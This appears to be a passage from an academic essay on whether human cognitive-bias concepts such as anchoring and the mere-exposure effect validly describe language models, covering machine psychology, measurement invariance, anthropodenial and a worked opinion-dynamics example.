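Owusu and colleagues found that low and high anchors act through many of the same connections inside a model, but this does not settle whether the human name fits, because nobody has a comparable map of a person's brain during an anchoring task. Millière and Rathkopf recommend comparing people and models by the steps of their computations, whether neurons or computer chips carry them out. That is sensible, but it requires a theory of human anchoring that specifies those steps. The version of the adjustment theory that specifies them most clearly, in which people move steadily away from the anchor, failed its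 recent tests.

The mere-exposure effect has the same problem. Zajonc explained it by a fear of new things, and there is no evidence that a model that grades summaries has anything like that fear. Processing fluency looks like a better match for low perplexity, but the resemblance is partly just in the wording. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for an expected token as for a surprising one, so predictable text is not easier for it to process in any obvious sense.

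### The case for borrowing

*Machine Psychology*, by Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), is the best-known argument for treating language models as participants in psychological experiments. Binz and Schulz, who co-wrote it, had been among the first to run such experiments, and had found some human biases in GPT-3. Researchers can run them on commercial models with secret inner workings, and on models too large for anyone to predict their behaviour from their components.

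The main benefit of using a human bias name is that it comes with a well-developed experimental method. A good experiment tests a hypothesis that predicts different behaviour depending on whether the system has some property, and it uses controls to rule out other explanations. Psychologists have spent decades devising such controls, including random anchors and Zajonc's rotation of words among exposure frequencies, and researchers can adapt many of them for models.

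A theory borrowed from human psychology can be useful even when its prediction fails. In people, paying more attention to an anchor usually strengthens its effect, so asking a model to repeat the anchor should increase anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* included an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and anchoring fell on all five decisions. With so few decisions, this could still be chance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, the instruction would be an easy remedy, and models would differ from people in a way that researchers might not have noticed without the human findings.

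Hagendorff and colleagues also defend using psychological terms for models. Psychologists explain human behaviour using terms such as "belief" that help them predict what people will do, even though they can't match each term to a particular set of neurons. Such terms could also help predict what models will do. This is a good argument for using a term that yields new predictions, but not for using one that merely redescribes the result.

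They acknowledge that the original experiments may have been in the models' training data, that small changes in wording can alter the results, and that psychological terms can give the public a false idea of what machines can do. They also report evidence that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the latest models of the time. That conclusion was premature for anchoring, which persists in several newer models, though Jhang found little of it in some of the strongest ones on factual questions.

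### Are human tests valid for models?

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and check their questions using answers from a particular human population, so the scores may mean something else outside that population.

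They express the relation between a trait and the answer to one question roughly as follows:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

A test item's loading shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose a personality test includes the statement "I talk a lot at parties". Among people, agreement may rise steeply with extraversion. If a model tends to agree with any statement, the item's loading for that model is close to zero, and an answer that suggests extraversion in a person doesn't indicate extraversion in the model. Measurement invariance requires that people or models with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must test for it before they compare groups.

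They also complain that many studies were almost certain to find a resemblance. For example, a model might answer 4 on a five-point scale to every question in a personality test. If half the questions are worded in reverse, the 4s on those count as 2s, and the average is 3. Average human scores in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have a normal personality even though its answers didn't depend on the questions.

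Anchoring experiments are less vulnerable to this, because a model that always gave the same answer would show no difference between high and low anchors. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly doubt the value of questionnaires in which models describe themselves, and prefer experiments in which different behaviours point to different explanations.

But the objection does apply to any claim that one model is more prone to anchoring than another in the way that one person might be. Psychologists have not measured such a trait reliably even in people, so a ranking of models has no established human trait to correspond to. Consistent scores would not be enough to support the claim either, because Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be highly repeatable and still biased.

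In some exposure studies, almost no result can also count against the comparison with people, because there is a label for a rise, a fall and no change in ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues, for example, had a label for each of the four patterns they found, including mild scepticism towards repetition and an "inverted" mere-exposure effect. In a better test, researchers would state in advance which ratings should rise, by how much, and what result would rule the effect out.

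Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, object to a more ambitious use of models, as replacements for human participants. They reworded questions slightly, in ways that greatly changed the meaning, and found notable differences between the answers of people and models. The answers differed even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychological studies. They recommend checking models against human answers in every new application. By that standard, Bouleimen and colleagues' tentative recommendation of Gemma for simulating the spread of misinformation is premature, because no people took part in their experiment.

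The objection does not undermine machine psychology as a whole, because researchers can study how models behave without using them as substitutes for people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, still describes the reliability and validity of human-centred tests for models as unresolved. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural experiments with studies of models' internal workings, because many psychological tasks rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines.

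### Are human standards too narrow?

Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake of judging models by human standards without good reason. They rely on the distinction between competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Researchers accept that a person may fail a test because of nerves, but often take a model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two errors anthropomorphism and "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for refusing to see human-like qualities in other animals.

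One form of this bias is to overlook an unrelated demand that makes a task harder for the model. For example, a model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, yet consistently give the grammatical one a higher probability. Anchoring can be hidden in the same way when an anchor changes a model's probabilities but not its answer.

The other form, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks a real ability because it works differently from people. If a model has learned a general method of addition that no human uses, it can still add. By analogy, a systematic pull towards irrelevant numbers could count as anchoring whatever mechanism produces it. This argument supports defining anchoring by its result, as Chapman and Johnson do, but not the strong conclusion, which is about the mechanism.

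Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text, so one could object that humans are the only appropriate standard of comparison. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that researchers should be ready to revise their categories as they learn how models work. If later experiments found that models respond in the same way to irrelevant numbers, irrelevant names and the positions of answers, a single new category might describe these responses better than three borrowed from human psychology.

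### How far can "anchoring" stretch?

Psychologists broadened the meaning of "anchoring" before computer scientists did. Chapman and Johnson describe theories in which people compare their driving with other people's by starting from their own ability and adjusting too little. The anchor is then a self-assessment rather than a number from an experimenter. In research on language models, the anchor can be an earlier score in the same reply or the position of an answer in a list.

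Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, stretch the term further. Two copies of a model debate statements such as "Pizza is better than sushi" for five rounds. Each starts with an assigned opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement), and the researchers measure its opinion after every round. "Anchoring bias" here means the pull of the first speaker's opening opinion on the second speaker. The statistical model separates this from the ordinary influence of one speaker on the other:

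ordinary influence = a × (other speaker's current opinion − own current opinion)

anchoring = b × (first speaker's opening opinion − second speaker's current opinion)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two effects, which can fade over the rounds. The anchoring term applies only to the second speaker.

Suppose the first speaker starts at +2 and the second at −1, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. In the first round, the first speaker's current opinion is also its opening opinion, so both differences for the second speaker are 3. If we ignore the other two biases in the model (a pull towards the language model's own view of the topic and a general tendency to agree), the second speaker moves by 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 points and the first by 0.9. The two differences are no longer equal in later rounds, once the first speaker has changed its opinion. But most of the movement happens in the first round or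 two, so the estimate of "anchoring" probably depends heavily on whether the second speaker moves further than the first.

It might for other reasons too. The first speaker has to state a position before reading any reply, and may then stay consistent with it. The second speaker's first message already responds to someone else's argument. Brockers and colleagues tested whether their method could recover the separate effects, but we could not tell from even an accurate estimate of b which explanation is correct.

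The argument for calling this anchoring is that an early opinion has a lasting influence, as an early number does in the human experiments. But the speakers exchange arguments rather than scores, so the second speaker may never see a number. Unlike a random anchor, an argument is also evidence, and there is no agreed norm for how much it should change an opinion about pizza. Brockers and colleagues describe anchoring as overvaluing the first opinion, but their model measures only how much influence that opinion has, which doesn't show that the influence is too large.

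In most of the six language models tested, this effect was smaller than both the influence of the model's own view and the ordinary influence of the other speaker. "First-speaker influence" would describe the measurement more accurately, without implying an error or a connection to the wheel-of-fortune experiment.
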